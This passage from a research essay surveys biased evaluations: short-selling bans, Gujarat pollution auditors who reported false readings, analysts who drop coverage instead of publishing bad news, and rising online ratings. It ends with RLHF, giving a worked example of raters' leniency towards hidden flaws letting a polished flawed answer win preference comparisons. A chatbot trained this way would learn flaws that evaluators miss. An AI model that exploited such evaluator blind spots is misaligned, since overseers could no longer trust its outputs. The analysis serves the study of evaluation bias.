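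Grullon and colleagues reported in 2015 that short selling of the pilot shares increased between the announcement and the launch, and that the share prices of small companies in the pilot fell. Black and colleagues used a fuller sample and did not find the increase in short selling. The fall in prices appeared only when small companies were defined by their assets rather than their market value. It also happened before anyone outside the SEC knew which companies would be in the pilot, so it is hard to see how the pilot could have caused it.

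More than 60 papers later attributed indirect effects to the pilot, on outcomes ranging from companies' investment to auditors' fees and workplace safety. Black and his co-authors re-examined four of them and found minimal support for their results. By the time they re-examined ten in *The Road to False Positives* (2025), the total had passed 80. None of the ten papers' main results survived a simple analysis. Part of the problem is that so many researchers used the same experiment. If they test 100 outcomes that the pilot did not affect, about five will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this and found that many published results from the pilot were no longer significant.

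Another difficulty is that short sellers could move between the pilot shares and the comparison group. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential pilot problems*, studied how aggressively short sellers traded, meaning how willing they were to accept the current price instead of waiting for a better one. After the pilot began in 2005, they became more aggressive in pilot shares and less aggressive in the others. When the SEC abolished the rule for every company in 2007, short sellers became more aggressive in all shares, including those that had been free of the rule for two years. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang suspect this was because traders could now short a whole basket of shares at once.

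A simple comparison of the two groups therefore exaggerates the effect of the rule change in 2005 and understates it in 2007. This probably strengthens the case that the pilot had no effect on prices. If short sellers moved from the other shares into the pilot shares in 2005, a gap in returns should have been easier to find, but Black and his co-authors did not find one.

### South Korea's bans

South Korea has since gone much further, banning short selling of all shares in March 2020. It lifted the ban for large companies in its main indexes in May 2021, then reimposed the full ban from November 2023 until the end of March 2025. The Financial Services Commission's *Stock Short Selling to be Fully Reinstated from March 31* (2025) confirmed the end of the ban a week in advance.

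The share index's move on 31 March 2025 is weak evidence of whether the ban had kept shares overpriced. Investors knew the date in advance, so owners who expected prices to fall could sell beforehand, and foreign news may also have moved the market that day. Even if short sellers did cause a fall, it might be temporary, and if prices recover within a week, the shares were probably not overpriced to begin with. Better evidence would be that the shares investors disagreed about most fell further than others and stayed down.

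It would also help to have some shares that traders still could not short, for comparison. There were none in 2025, because the ban ended for every listed share at once. The partial reopening in 2021 is more useful for this, since traders could short large companies but not small ones. But large and small companies differ in many other ways, so a study would have to show that their shares had moved together before the reopening.

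Some restrictions on short selling also remained after the ban ended. Under an existing scheme, the authorities suspend short selling of a share for a day after a surge in short sales. The Financial Services Commission expanded the scheme for two months, and planned to use it in April about twice as often as trading in 2018–19 would have required. Institutions also needed new computer systems or procedures to prove that they had borrowed the shares they sold. A week before the reopening, 83 institutions were ready. Together they had accounted for about 86% of short sales before the ban. Comparing Korean prices before and after March 2025 therefore means comparing a ban with a restricted market.

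### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, experimenters can set a share's true value and switch short selling on and off. Fellner and Theissen ran 18 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with ten students trading for money. In most sessions, a share was worth either 100 or 200, with equal odds, and each student received a private hint that was correct either 60% or 80% of the time. Each group traded for ten rounds with short selling and ten without. In two sessions, nobody received a hint.

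The more reliable hints produced more disagreement. A student who trusted a 60% hint would value the share at 140 or 160, and with an 80% hint at 120 or 180. These were the average prices:

| Hints | True value | Short selling allowed | Short selling banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 or 200 | 128 | 133 |
| 60% correct | 100 | 141 | 152 |
| 60% correct | 200 | 152 | 153 |
| 80% correct | 100 | 127 | 134 |
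| 80% correct | 200 | 177 | 179 |

Overall, the ban on short selling raised prices by about 5 units, or 3.3% of the share's average value of 150. It raised prices even when there were no hints to disagree about, and the effect was no larger when the students disagreed more. The effect was also not clearly smaller among students who had taken part before.

In the sessions with hints, the ban affected prices more when the share was worth only 100. This roughly matches Diamond and Verrecchia's model, in which a ban mainly slows the response to bad news. The evidence is weak, though, because only the rise from 141 to 152 is statistically significant. In the sessions without hints, prices were below 150 under both rules, so the ban brought them closer to the average value.

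Fellner and Theissen suggest that disagreement made no difference because their students knew exactly how reliable the hints were, whereas investors in real markets often trust their own information too much. If so, the experiment may not have produced the kind of disagreement Miller's argument requires, in which people stick to their opinions.

Allowing short selling can also push prices too low. In *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes*, Haruvy and Noussair (2006) found that looser limits on short selling lowered prices in laboratory markets but did not make them follow the share's true value. Fellner and Theissen note in their review that prices could be significantly below that value when short selling was allowed. Haruvy and Noussair argue that prices depend on how much traders may sell short and how much cash others have to buy shares. Prices can therefore be too pessimistic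 when selling is easy and buying is hard.

*The effect of short selling and borrowing on market prices* (2019) tested short selling in other laboratory markets, with and without the option to buy on credit. Neither short selling nor borrowing had a significant effect on prices, because markets under the same rules varied so much. Traders based their forecasts on past prices under all the rules.

### When the effect is large and how long it lasts

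The large pricing errors, of 10% or more, appeared where many people wanted to short a share and few could borrow it, or where the company was fighting its critics. Where short sellers faced only a few minutes' delay, or one lender among many withdrew, researchers have not agreed on any effect. Pessimists may not sell short even when they easily can. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, investors could easily short the Nasdaq index using futures, but Lamont and Jeremy Stein found that short selling of Nasdaq shares fell as their prices rose. Lamont suggests that risk, institutional rules, custom or ignorance may have held investors back.

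Some corrections take much longer than others. If Harris and his co-authors are right about 2008, part of the inflation in share prices was gone about two weeks after the ban ended. The shares that joined the New York lending list had been getting more expensive for months. Their prices, relative to the companies' book value, peaked at 30% above average in the quarter before they joined and were still 5% above average three quarters later. Shares in companies that fought short sellers took longest to correct, with low returns for more than a year.

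Palm's overpricing took several months to shrink. Short sellers gradually found more shares to borrow, partly because people who bought borrowed shares let others borrow them again. By 14 July 2000, according to Lamont's figures, traders had sold short the equivalent of 147.6% of the shares available to the public, and the implied value of the rest of 3Com was positive again. Short selling was therefore heaviest after most of the overpricing had gone. Someone using the number of short sales to judge Palm's overpricing would have been least concerned in March, when the overpricing was greatest.

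## Auditors and stock analysts who depend on those they judge

Short sellers can look for faults in a company without its permission. Auditors and stock analysts often depend on the company they judge for fees, information or future work, as AI safety testers may depend on AI companies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors in this position reported false readings. Stock analysts who have bad news about a company can instead stop publishing forecasts for it, which leaves investors to notice that the forecast is missing.

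### How Gujarat's auditors reported pollution

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories that might pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its findings to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify firms that filed false reports.

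Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many auditors were not taking pollution measurements. Most plants in the study made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that 10,000 to 15,000 rupees was enough to buy a report.

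To test a new system, the researchers and the board randomly assigned half of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to it in 2009. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 233 plants remained under the new system and 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Auditors had little reason to invent violations, because the bonus rewarded agreement with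 the re-check rather than the number of violations reported.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know they might be re-checked. For particulate matter (soot and dust), the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit. The re-checks found 59% over it, so the auditors had missed at least 88% of the plants over the limit. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. The auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

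The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had made clean plants look dirtier than they were. They probably did this because writing down a standard figure was cheaper than measuring. The false readings therefore came partly from skipped work, as well as from a wish to please the client.

There is a more innocent explanation for some of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the re-checks were a surprise. But this does not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. Plants under the new system also knew the dates of their audits, and their auditors reported many more violations. These are the approximate results for all pollutants:

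| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | According to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at plants under the new system. The change therefore was not due to better auditors. These firms could evidently measure pollution properly when they had reason to, so their earlier reports were not due to inability.

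About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the estimate falls to 0.11. Duflo and her co-authors think the high readings are genuine because those plants had a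 history of violations.

The board had never trusted the old audits and gave them little more than a formal review. So the optimistic figures did not mislead it, but it could not tell which plants with passing reports were dirty.

About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. Among plants that did file, the drop in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Duflo and her co-authors take this as a sign that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the old system, which would keep their pollution out of the audit record even if auditors were honest.

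### What the Gujarat experiment cannot separate

The plants under the new system got the random auditor, the central payment and the re-checks together. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed or whether a cheaper version would have worked.

The bonuses for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, so their effect can be roughly estimated. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The bonuses are a likely cause, although the researchers did not randomise their timing and something else may have changed at that point. Weaker evidence suggests that re-checks mattered too. Auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had recently re-checked one of their client plants.

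Duflo and her co-authors doubt that any of the changes would work alone. Without re-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An auditor chosen at random would skip the laboratory tests if the fee did not cover them. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

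Duflo and colleagues report in a later summary that Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that the two-year test was short, and that the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Why stock analysts keep quiet

Many stock analysts work for brokerages, where they forecast companies' profits and recommend which shares to buy or sell. *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News* (Scherbina, 2002) describes the pressures on them. Accurate forecasts build an analyst's reputation. But good news brings brokers more business, as Miller argued, and organising a share issue for a company pays much better than trading commissions. Critics may also lose access to managers. In 2001, according to other analysts, AOL stopped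 returning calls from two Merrill Lynch analysts who had downgraded it.

Optimism can help an analyst's career too. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik compared analysts' forecasts with their later job moves. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage, but among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones were more likely to make such a move. When an analyst's employer had helped a company sell its shares, accuracy about that company mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered more.

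An analyst with bad news therefore has a reason to stay silent. Publishing the news may anger the company, and a falsely optimistic forecast will look foolish when the company reports its profits.

McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, found that analysts do behave this way. They compared shares that analysts had just begun to cover, continued to cover, or were about to drop. Analysts rated the new ones highest and those they later dropped lowest. The companies' later profits, relative to shareholders' investment, followed the same order. According to Stanford University's account of the study, companies that none of these analysts covered did even worse.

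Scherbina notes that forecasts for newly covered companies were less inflated than analysts' last forecasts for companies they then dropped. This suggests that analysts sincerely liked the companies they added. Their published opinions were too favourable as a group because analysts with bad news had stopped covering the companies concerned.

### Whether investors allow for the silence

Scherbina worked out how this kind of silence would affect the average forecast. Suppose a company will earn $2.00 a share and analysts' private forecasts form a bell curve around that figure, but nobody publishes a forecast below $1.90. The average published forecast is then

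2.00 + σ × φ(a) / Φ(a), with a = 0.10 / σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the private forecasts, φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of its area to the left of a. If σ is 10 cents, 16% of analysts stay silent and the published average is $2.03. If σ is 20 cents, 31% stay silent and the average is $2.10. Doubling the disagreement more than triples the error in the average, so investors should subtract more from it when analysts disagree more.

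To test whether investors do this, Scherbina studied American shares from 1983 to 2000 that at least two analysts followed. The average forecast was most inflated, and fell most during the year, for companies whose analysts disagreed most.

She then estimated, for each company, how well disagreement predicted the error in the average forecast, and looked at share prices over the three days around each profit announcement. Shares did worse when the predictable disappointment was larger (a t-statistic of 4.2, where about 2 is enough for significance). Disagreement had no significant effect apart from this (t = 1.1). At least some investors had therefore taken the published forecasts too literally. If investors had allowed for the missing forecasts, the predictable part of the error would already have been in the price, and its confirmation would not have moved the shares.

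The test has weaknesses. Scherbina had not yet adjusted the margins of error to account for the first step being an estimate. She also seems to have estimated each company's pattern from the whole period, which investors could not have done at the time. The lowest published forecasts fell during the year as well, which is hard to explain if the only distortion is that pessimists stay silent. Analysts may also have started the year with deliberately high forecasts. The test is therefore better evidence that investors failed to correct for optimism than that silence caused all of that optimism.

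Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, measures silence more directly, using the proportion of analysts who stop revising their annual forecasts for a company. When more analysts had stopped revising, the company's profits were more likely to disappoint and its share price was more likely to fall around the earnings announcement. Share prices reflected this warning only after a significant delay.

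*Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) starts from the idea that analysts with limited time prefer to cover companies they expect to do well. It found that shares with unusually many analysts returned about 0.8 percentage points a month more than shares with unusually few. Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov found in *Analyst Bias and Mispricing* that predictable errors in analysts' forecasts predicted later returns, especially for companies that are hard to value.

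Shi and Yang (2024), in *The Truth of Silence*, studied stock analysts in China, who almost never publish criticism. Of 866,871 reports between 2010 and 2023, about 90% recommended buying and only 0.13% recommended selling. For each share, Shi and Yang averaged the time since the last report from each brokerage that had covered it in the past year. The tenth of shares with the longest silences lost an average of 0.28% in the following month, while the tenth with the shortest gained 0.71%. Longer silences also predicted worse profits and more bad news in the press.

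Analysts may have been too busy to write, and fewer favourable reports could mean fewer buyers even if there was no bad news to hide. China requires companies to disclose analysts' visits, so Shi and Yang could test this by looking at companies that analysts had visited during the silence. The gap in monthly returns was 1.08 points for these companies and 0.95 for the rest. Inattention cannot explain the gap among the visited companies, though it may explain some of the gap among the others.

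### Who corrects for it

Some investors do respond to analysts' silence. In Scherbina's 2008 study, institutions such as investment funds tended to sell shares as more analysts went quiet, which reduced the overpricing. Shi and Yang found that Chinese institutions also sold such shares, but gradually. These institutions may have better information than the public. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) reviews earlier evidence that analysts give useful information to fund managers privately while making overly optimistic recommendations to a large audience of small investors. If so, some fund managers can ask analysts directly what their silence means.

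Some investors do their own research when analysts stop covering a company. Chen (2018) studied companies that lost analysts because brokerages had closed, so the loss of coverage did not reflect anyone's opinion of the company. Hedge funds had a reason to replace the lost research because they could profit from what they found. They gathered more information about these companies, traded their shares more aggressively and earned higher returns on them, which made up for much of the loss in price accuracy.

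Whether such investors correct the price also depends on whether they can trade. In Scherbina's 2002 data, shares with more disagreement did significantly worse later when disagreement did not increase trading in them, but not when it did. This fits Miller's argument that shares become too expensive when pessimists cannot sell.

### When pleasing a company calls for pessimism

Analysts who want to please a company sometimes make forecasts that are too low. Managers like to report higher profits than analysts expected, which is easier if analysts leave out some good news. Philip Berger, Chad Ham and Zachary Kaplan studied 8,860 analysts, according to a summary by WashU, a university in St Louis. Analysts revised 19.5% of their forecasts for the current quarter's profits downwards and 13% upwards. For share price targets and later profits, upward revisions were more common, at 11.2% against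 9.3%. The analysts seem to have withheld good news where a high forecast would be awkward for the company and to have been more generous elsewhere.

Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, found that when analysts covered a bank that might one day employ them, their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic. The optimistic forecast made the bank's prospects look good, and the pessimistic one would have been easier for the bank to beat. The same analysts did not do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them.

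The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement of 2003, in which American regulators made large investment banks separate their research from their dealmaking. This removed one source of dependence, but analysts still cared about their next job, and the change may have made that concern more important.

### False reports and missing ones

A false pollution reading is easy to expose by measuring again, but an analyst who drops a company leaves no claim to check. However, anyone with the records can count how many analysts have stopped covering a company, while a false passing reading looks the same as a true one. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports showed a suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit, but not which plants exceeded it.

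The remedies also differ. Paying analysts for accuracy could even encourage them to withhold difficult forecasts to protect a good record. They would also have to be required to publish, and someone else would have to choose the companies they cover. Comparing their forecasts with actual profits would then replace the re-checks.

There is little evidence that either signal drifted. Under Gujarat's old system, the pollution that auditors reported stayed roughly level over the two years, although the researchers did not measure true pollution often enough to know whether the gap between reported and true levels was growing. American analysts' optimism about a given year's profits shrank as the results approached. In China, the share of reports that recommended buying rose between 2010 and 2023. This could mean that analysts became less critical or that they stopped covering weak companies sooner,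 and counting recommendations can't show which.

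## Online marketplace ratings that rise over time

Online marketplaces offer clearer evidence of drift than audits or analysts' forecasts, because some of them hold years of ratings and a second record of what the raters thought. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, measured how much silence can inflate ratings on eBay, using 51,062 auctions of rare coins between April and September 2002. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published every rating immediately. About 99% of the ratings were positive. But buyers gave no rating after 32% of sales, and Dellarocas and Wood estimate that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied.

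### Estimating dissatisfaction from silence

Sellers gave no rating after 22.5% of sales. If buyers and sellers had decided independently whether to rate, neither would have left a rating after about 7% of sales, but neither did after 11.8%. One possible reason is that some sales disappointed both sides, and mildly disappointed people rarely post ratings.

To turn this idea into an estimate, Dellarocas and Wood assume that everyone either rates honestly or says nothing. Each side can then do four things (post one of the three ratings or stay silent), which makes 16 combinations per sale. How often each combination occurs depends on how many sales went well or badly, and on how often people report each kind of experience. For example, the share of sales in which both sides post a positive rating is

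F = π × b × s.

Here π is the share of sales that satisfied both sides, b is the share of satisfied buyers who post a rating, and s is the share of satisfied sellers who post one. The 16 combinations give 16 equations with 15 unknowns. Dellarocas and Wood looked for the values that best fit the actual counts.

This simple version leaves out that people return favours. If praise from a seller prompts the buyer to reply, ratings will come in pairs even when nobody is disappointed. The 78.9% estimate therefore comes from a fuller version that also uses the order and dates of the ratings. Dates help because good sales finish quickly, while bad ones take longer as the two sides argue. A positive rating from the seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers posted one in return, and cut by almost two thirds the rate at which mildly dissatisfied buyers posted a neutral one. Very dissatisfied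 buyers became more likely to complain, probably because the seller had already used their only rating and could no longer retaliate.

For 1,000 buyers who have not yet received a rating from the seller, the estimates imply roughly the following:

| Buyer's experience | Buyers | Ratings they post |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 789 | 534 positive |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 204 | 5 neutral |
| Very dissatisfied | 7 | 5 or 6 negative |

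About 98% of these marketplace ratings are positive. Most of the criticism that goes unsaid is mild, since furious buyers usually speak up.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Dellarocas and Wood argue that strangers who trade only once gain nothing by lying, but if some disappointed buyers posted positive ratings to be nice, fewer than 78.9% were satisfied. The estimate could also be too pessimistic. Half of the coins sold for $15.50 or less, and if neither side bothered to rate a cheap coin, the method may count their indifference as disappointment. Nobody asked the silent buyers what they thought, so the 20.4% is best treated as a rough estimate.

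Some buyers had good reason to fear retaliation. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006–07. When both sides were unhappy with each other, the seller posted second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days if the buyer had praised them. Retaliation could also discourage future buyers who saw it from complaining. And because eBay deleted ratings if both sides agreed, a seller who retaliated could offer to withdraw their rating if the buyer did the same.

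### A labour market where ratings kept rising

The coin auctions cover less than five months, so they can reveal a bias but not drift. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, had data from 2007 to 2016 for a large online labour market, where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming, graphic design and data entry. The average rating that employers gave rose from 3.74 stars out of five to 4.85. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. (The paper's introduction says that this took six years, but its charts give these figures for the start and end of the whole period, which is over nine.)

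Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces studied: another labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental site and a site for local services. The published version of *Reputation Inflation* (2022) likewise reports that ratings became substantially more positive in five marketplaces.

Filippas and his co-authors found the same rise in ratings among first-time employers, new freelancers, cheap jobs and expensive jobs, so a change in who used the site or what they paid for does not explain it. But the freelancers' work could have improved in all of these groups. To separate better work from lower standards, the researchers needed another measure of how satisfied employers were.

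One such measure was a private rating that the platform began asking employers for alongside the public one, promising not to show it to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private while criticising them in public.

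This gap alone shows only that public ratings were too generous. The evidence of drift is that over nine months, employers' average private scores fell, meaning they were a little less satisfied, while their average public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. By the end, the two averages had moved 3.5 percentage points apart.

The private ratings cover only a short period, but employers had been writing comments since the beginning. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on comments from one early quarter to predict how many stars an employer would give, based on the text alone. They then applied it to later comments, which gave the ratings that employers would have awarded by the early standard. The average actual rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average predicted rating only reached 4.25. Lower standards therefore account for

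(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

of the rise. Training the model on a later period gives 57%.

A simpler check is to compare the stars given with the same wording in different years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. It seems likely that the language of the comments has become more generous too, since one employer praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If so, the true share of inflation is higher than these estimates.

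The remaining 32% to 43% of the rise may still reflect happier employers. None of these measures can show whether the work was good, because an employer who overlooks a security hole will be as pleased in private as in public. The drift that Filippas and colleagues measured comes from employers holding back criticism they had already formed.

### How a kind rating raises the price of an honest one

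Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in an earlier version of *Reputation Inflation*, argue that employers' disincentive to criticise freelancers grows over time, because the harm a rating does depends on the ratings other freelancers get. If the disincentive stayed constant, ratings would be too high but would not keep rising.

In early 2007, four stars was above average, so a slightly disappointed employer who thought a freelancer's work deserved three could give four without harming the freelancer. As more employers did this, the average rose and low ratings became rarer, so people who were hiring took the remaining ones more seriously. Four stars then began to look like a warning, and employers who did not want to hurt a freelancer had to give five. Between 2014 and 2016, about 91% of ratings were above four stars.

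The 2020 paper also has a formal model, with only good and bad ratings. An employer who received bad work reports it honestly if

b > c × Δw,

where b is what honesty is worth to the employer, Δw is the pay that the freelancer loses by getting a bad rating instead of a good one, and c is the fraction of that loss that the employer feels. The employer may feel it through guilt, or because the freelancer complains or stops cooperating.

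Suppose that half of the freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%, as in one of the paper's examples. A freelancer's next pay equals their chance of success, judged from their latest rating. Suppose also that honesty is worth 0.09 to every employer, and that c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone starts out honest, and then some employers find that honesty isn't worth it:

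| | At the start | Once the market settles |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who report bad work honestly | 100% | 40% |
| Jobs done well | 50% | 50% |
| Jobs rated good | 50% | 80% |
| Next pay after a good rating | 0.68 | 0.545 |
| Next pay after a bad rating | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Ratings rise from 50% good to 80% good, although the work stays the same. But the harm done by a bad rating shrinks from 0.36 to 0.225, because a good rating is no longer strong evidence of skill. This is the opposite of the verbal argument's conclusion. Ratings rise in this model only because employers start out more honest than is in their interest, and the rise slows and then stops.

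An extension in the paper's appendix comes closer to the verbal argument. It adds disastrous work, which only bad freelancers produce and which employers always report. As employers stop reporting ordinary failures, more of the bad ratings come from disasters, so a bad rating becomes stronger evidence of a bad freelancer. The argument that criticism becomes more and more costly therefore depends on people still reporting the worst cases while excusing the mild ones. The eBay estimates suggest that buyers there did this.

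Product ratings often don't rise over time, presumably because few people feel guilty about giving a product a bad review. Filippas and colleagues cite two studies of Amazon in which average reviews became more negative over time. One found that the customers who valued a product most tended to buy it first, so early reviews were more favourable.

Raters may also learn to be generous from the people around them. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of reviewers on one platform, found that newcomers were less likely to inflate their ratings, and that reviewers went through a phase of inflating them as they became part of the community. In the labour market, however, ratings from first-time employers rose too. Perhaps these employers could already see from freelancers' profiles what ratings were normal.

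### When private scores began to count

In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private scores, the platform announced that it would show each freelancer's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. Employers therefore had little new reason to fear an angry freelancer, but those who did not want to damage a freelancer's career now had a reason to give generous scores in private too.

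Private scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues again used the comments to predict scores, and found that after the change, actual scores rose by about 0.13 points relative to the predictions, on a ten-point scale. The increase was almost the same when they compared each employer's scores before and after, so it did not come from a new set of employers. The gap between actual and predicted scores also kept widening, by about 0.01 points a month.

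The effect is small, and the platform changed the rule for everyone at once, so there were no unaffected employers for comparison. Still, better hiring is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have made the comments warmer. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers mainly wanted to avoid harming freelancers. They also acknowledge that freelancers may have started telling employers how much the private scores mattered, in which case some of the pressure still came from freelancers.

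The 2019 version projected that the average private score would reach the maximum about seven years after the change if it kept rising at the same rate. It would probably take longer, because the rise slows over time in the paper's own model, and the public ratings also rose fastest in the first year.

### How much readers can still learn

Biased ratings can still be useful to a reader who knows about the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate that 25 transactions are enough to tell a good eBay seller from a bad one with more than 95% likelihood, despite the bias. Bad sellers still get more complaints than good ones, and a buyer can learn that 97% positive ratings is a poor record, because even the eBay seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%, according to a study that Filippas and colleagues cite.

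Drift makes ratings harder to interpret. Four stars in 2007 and four stars in 2015 mean different things, so a reader has to know when an employer gave a rating. Once 85% of jobs receive exactly five stars, no adjustment can show which of those jobs went better.

### What marketplaces have tried

A common remedy is to hide both ratings until both sides have posted, so neither can retaliate with a bad rating. The labour market used this rule from the start, but its ratings still rose. When Airbnb introduced it, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%, according to research that Filippas and colleagues cite. The rule prevents one kind of retaliation, but a guest who liked the host will still hesitate to report a problem such as a mouldy bathroom.

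Bolton and his co-authors advised eBay on its redesign and considered hidden ratings as one option. They worried that without the chance to reciprocate, people would have less reason to leave ratings. Sellers rated 87.4% of buyers who had already rated them, but only 51.4% of those who had not. If satisfied people stopped leaving ratings, the ratings could become too negative. In spring 2007, eBay chose a milder change that kept the old ratings and let buyers add detailed scores for sellers, who could not give detailed scores in return.

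eBay later went further and stopped sellers from giving negative ratings to buyers who had criticised them. Filippas and colleagues cite a study by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, who found that the ratings became more informative and buyers more satisfied. This is the most successful of these remedies, and it removed a penalty that sellers had been imposing on their critics. It also left sellers with less protection against unreasonable buyers. Bolton and colleagues had already heard anecdotes of buyers using the threat of a bad rating as blackmail. Such side effects are common: Sterner, in *Biases in online reputation systems*, surveys the evidence and finds that a change that reduces one distortion often makes another worse.

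Some institutions limit how many people can receive the top rating. In the US Army, senior officers may describe no more than half of the officers they rate as "most qualified". This limit prevents everyone from getting the top rating, but it forces raters to mark some people down even if all of them did well. It is also hard to apply in a marketplace, where most employers rate one freelancer at a time. Adding a sixth star would let employers give ratings above five, but Filippas and colleagues expect that ratings would soon rise to the new maximum.

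Dellarocas and Wood wanted eBay to publish how many of a trader's sales had received no rating from the other party. Two sellers could each make 100 sales and receive only positive ratings, one from 90 buyers and the other from 50. Both would have a perfect record on eBay's measure, but the second would have many more silent customers, some of whom were probably unhappy. The same count would help with any voluntary rating, including the thumbs-up clicks of chatbot users.

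Dellarocas and Wood did not test their proposal, which would give readers information that raters had not chosen to reveal. It might work well at first. But once buyers learned that silence hurt a seller, kind or nervous buyers would probably start posting positive ratings instead of saying nothing, just as employers raised their private scores when those scores began to count.

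## Human preference labels and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

Employers in an online marketplace rate each job on its own, so the average rating can rise for years as they become more lenient. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Comparing answers removes some kinds of leniency from the training signal, but not leniency towards flaws that are hard to see.

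### How a choice becomes a reward

A reward model gives every answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) for the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the raters' choices, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

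Since only the difference between scores counts, leniency that applies equally to all answers cancels out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* cites a proof that even unlimited comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which behaviour scores highest. But shared leniency matters if someone compares a score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark for release. Leniency towards one kind of flaw doesn't cancel out, because it raises the scores of only those answers that contain the flaw.

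Suppose that a sound answer is worth 1.0 and a polished answer with a hidden flaw is worth 0.4:

| Raters' leniency | Sound answer's score | Flawed answer's score | Sound answer wins | Flawed answer reaches a pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.4 | 65% | No |
| 0.5 for every answer | 1.5 | 0.9 | 65% | Yes |
| 0.8 for the hidden flaw only | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% | Yes |

In the last row the flawed answer wins more often than it loses, so training pushes the chatbot towards the flaw.

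A flaw that both answers share also has no effect on which one is preferred, so no label records it. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers may be wrong.

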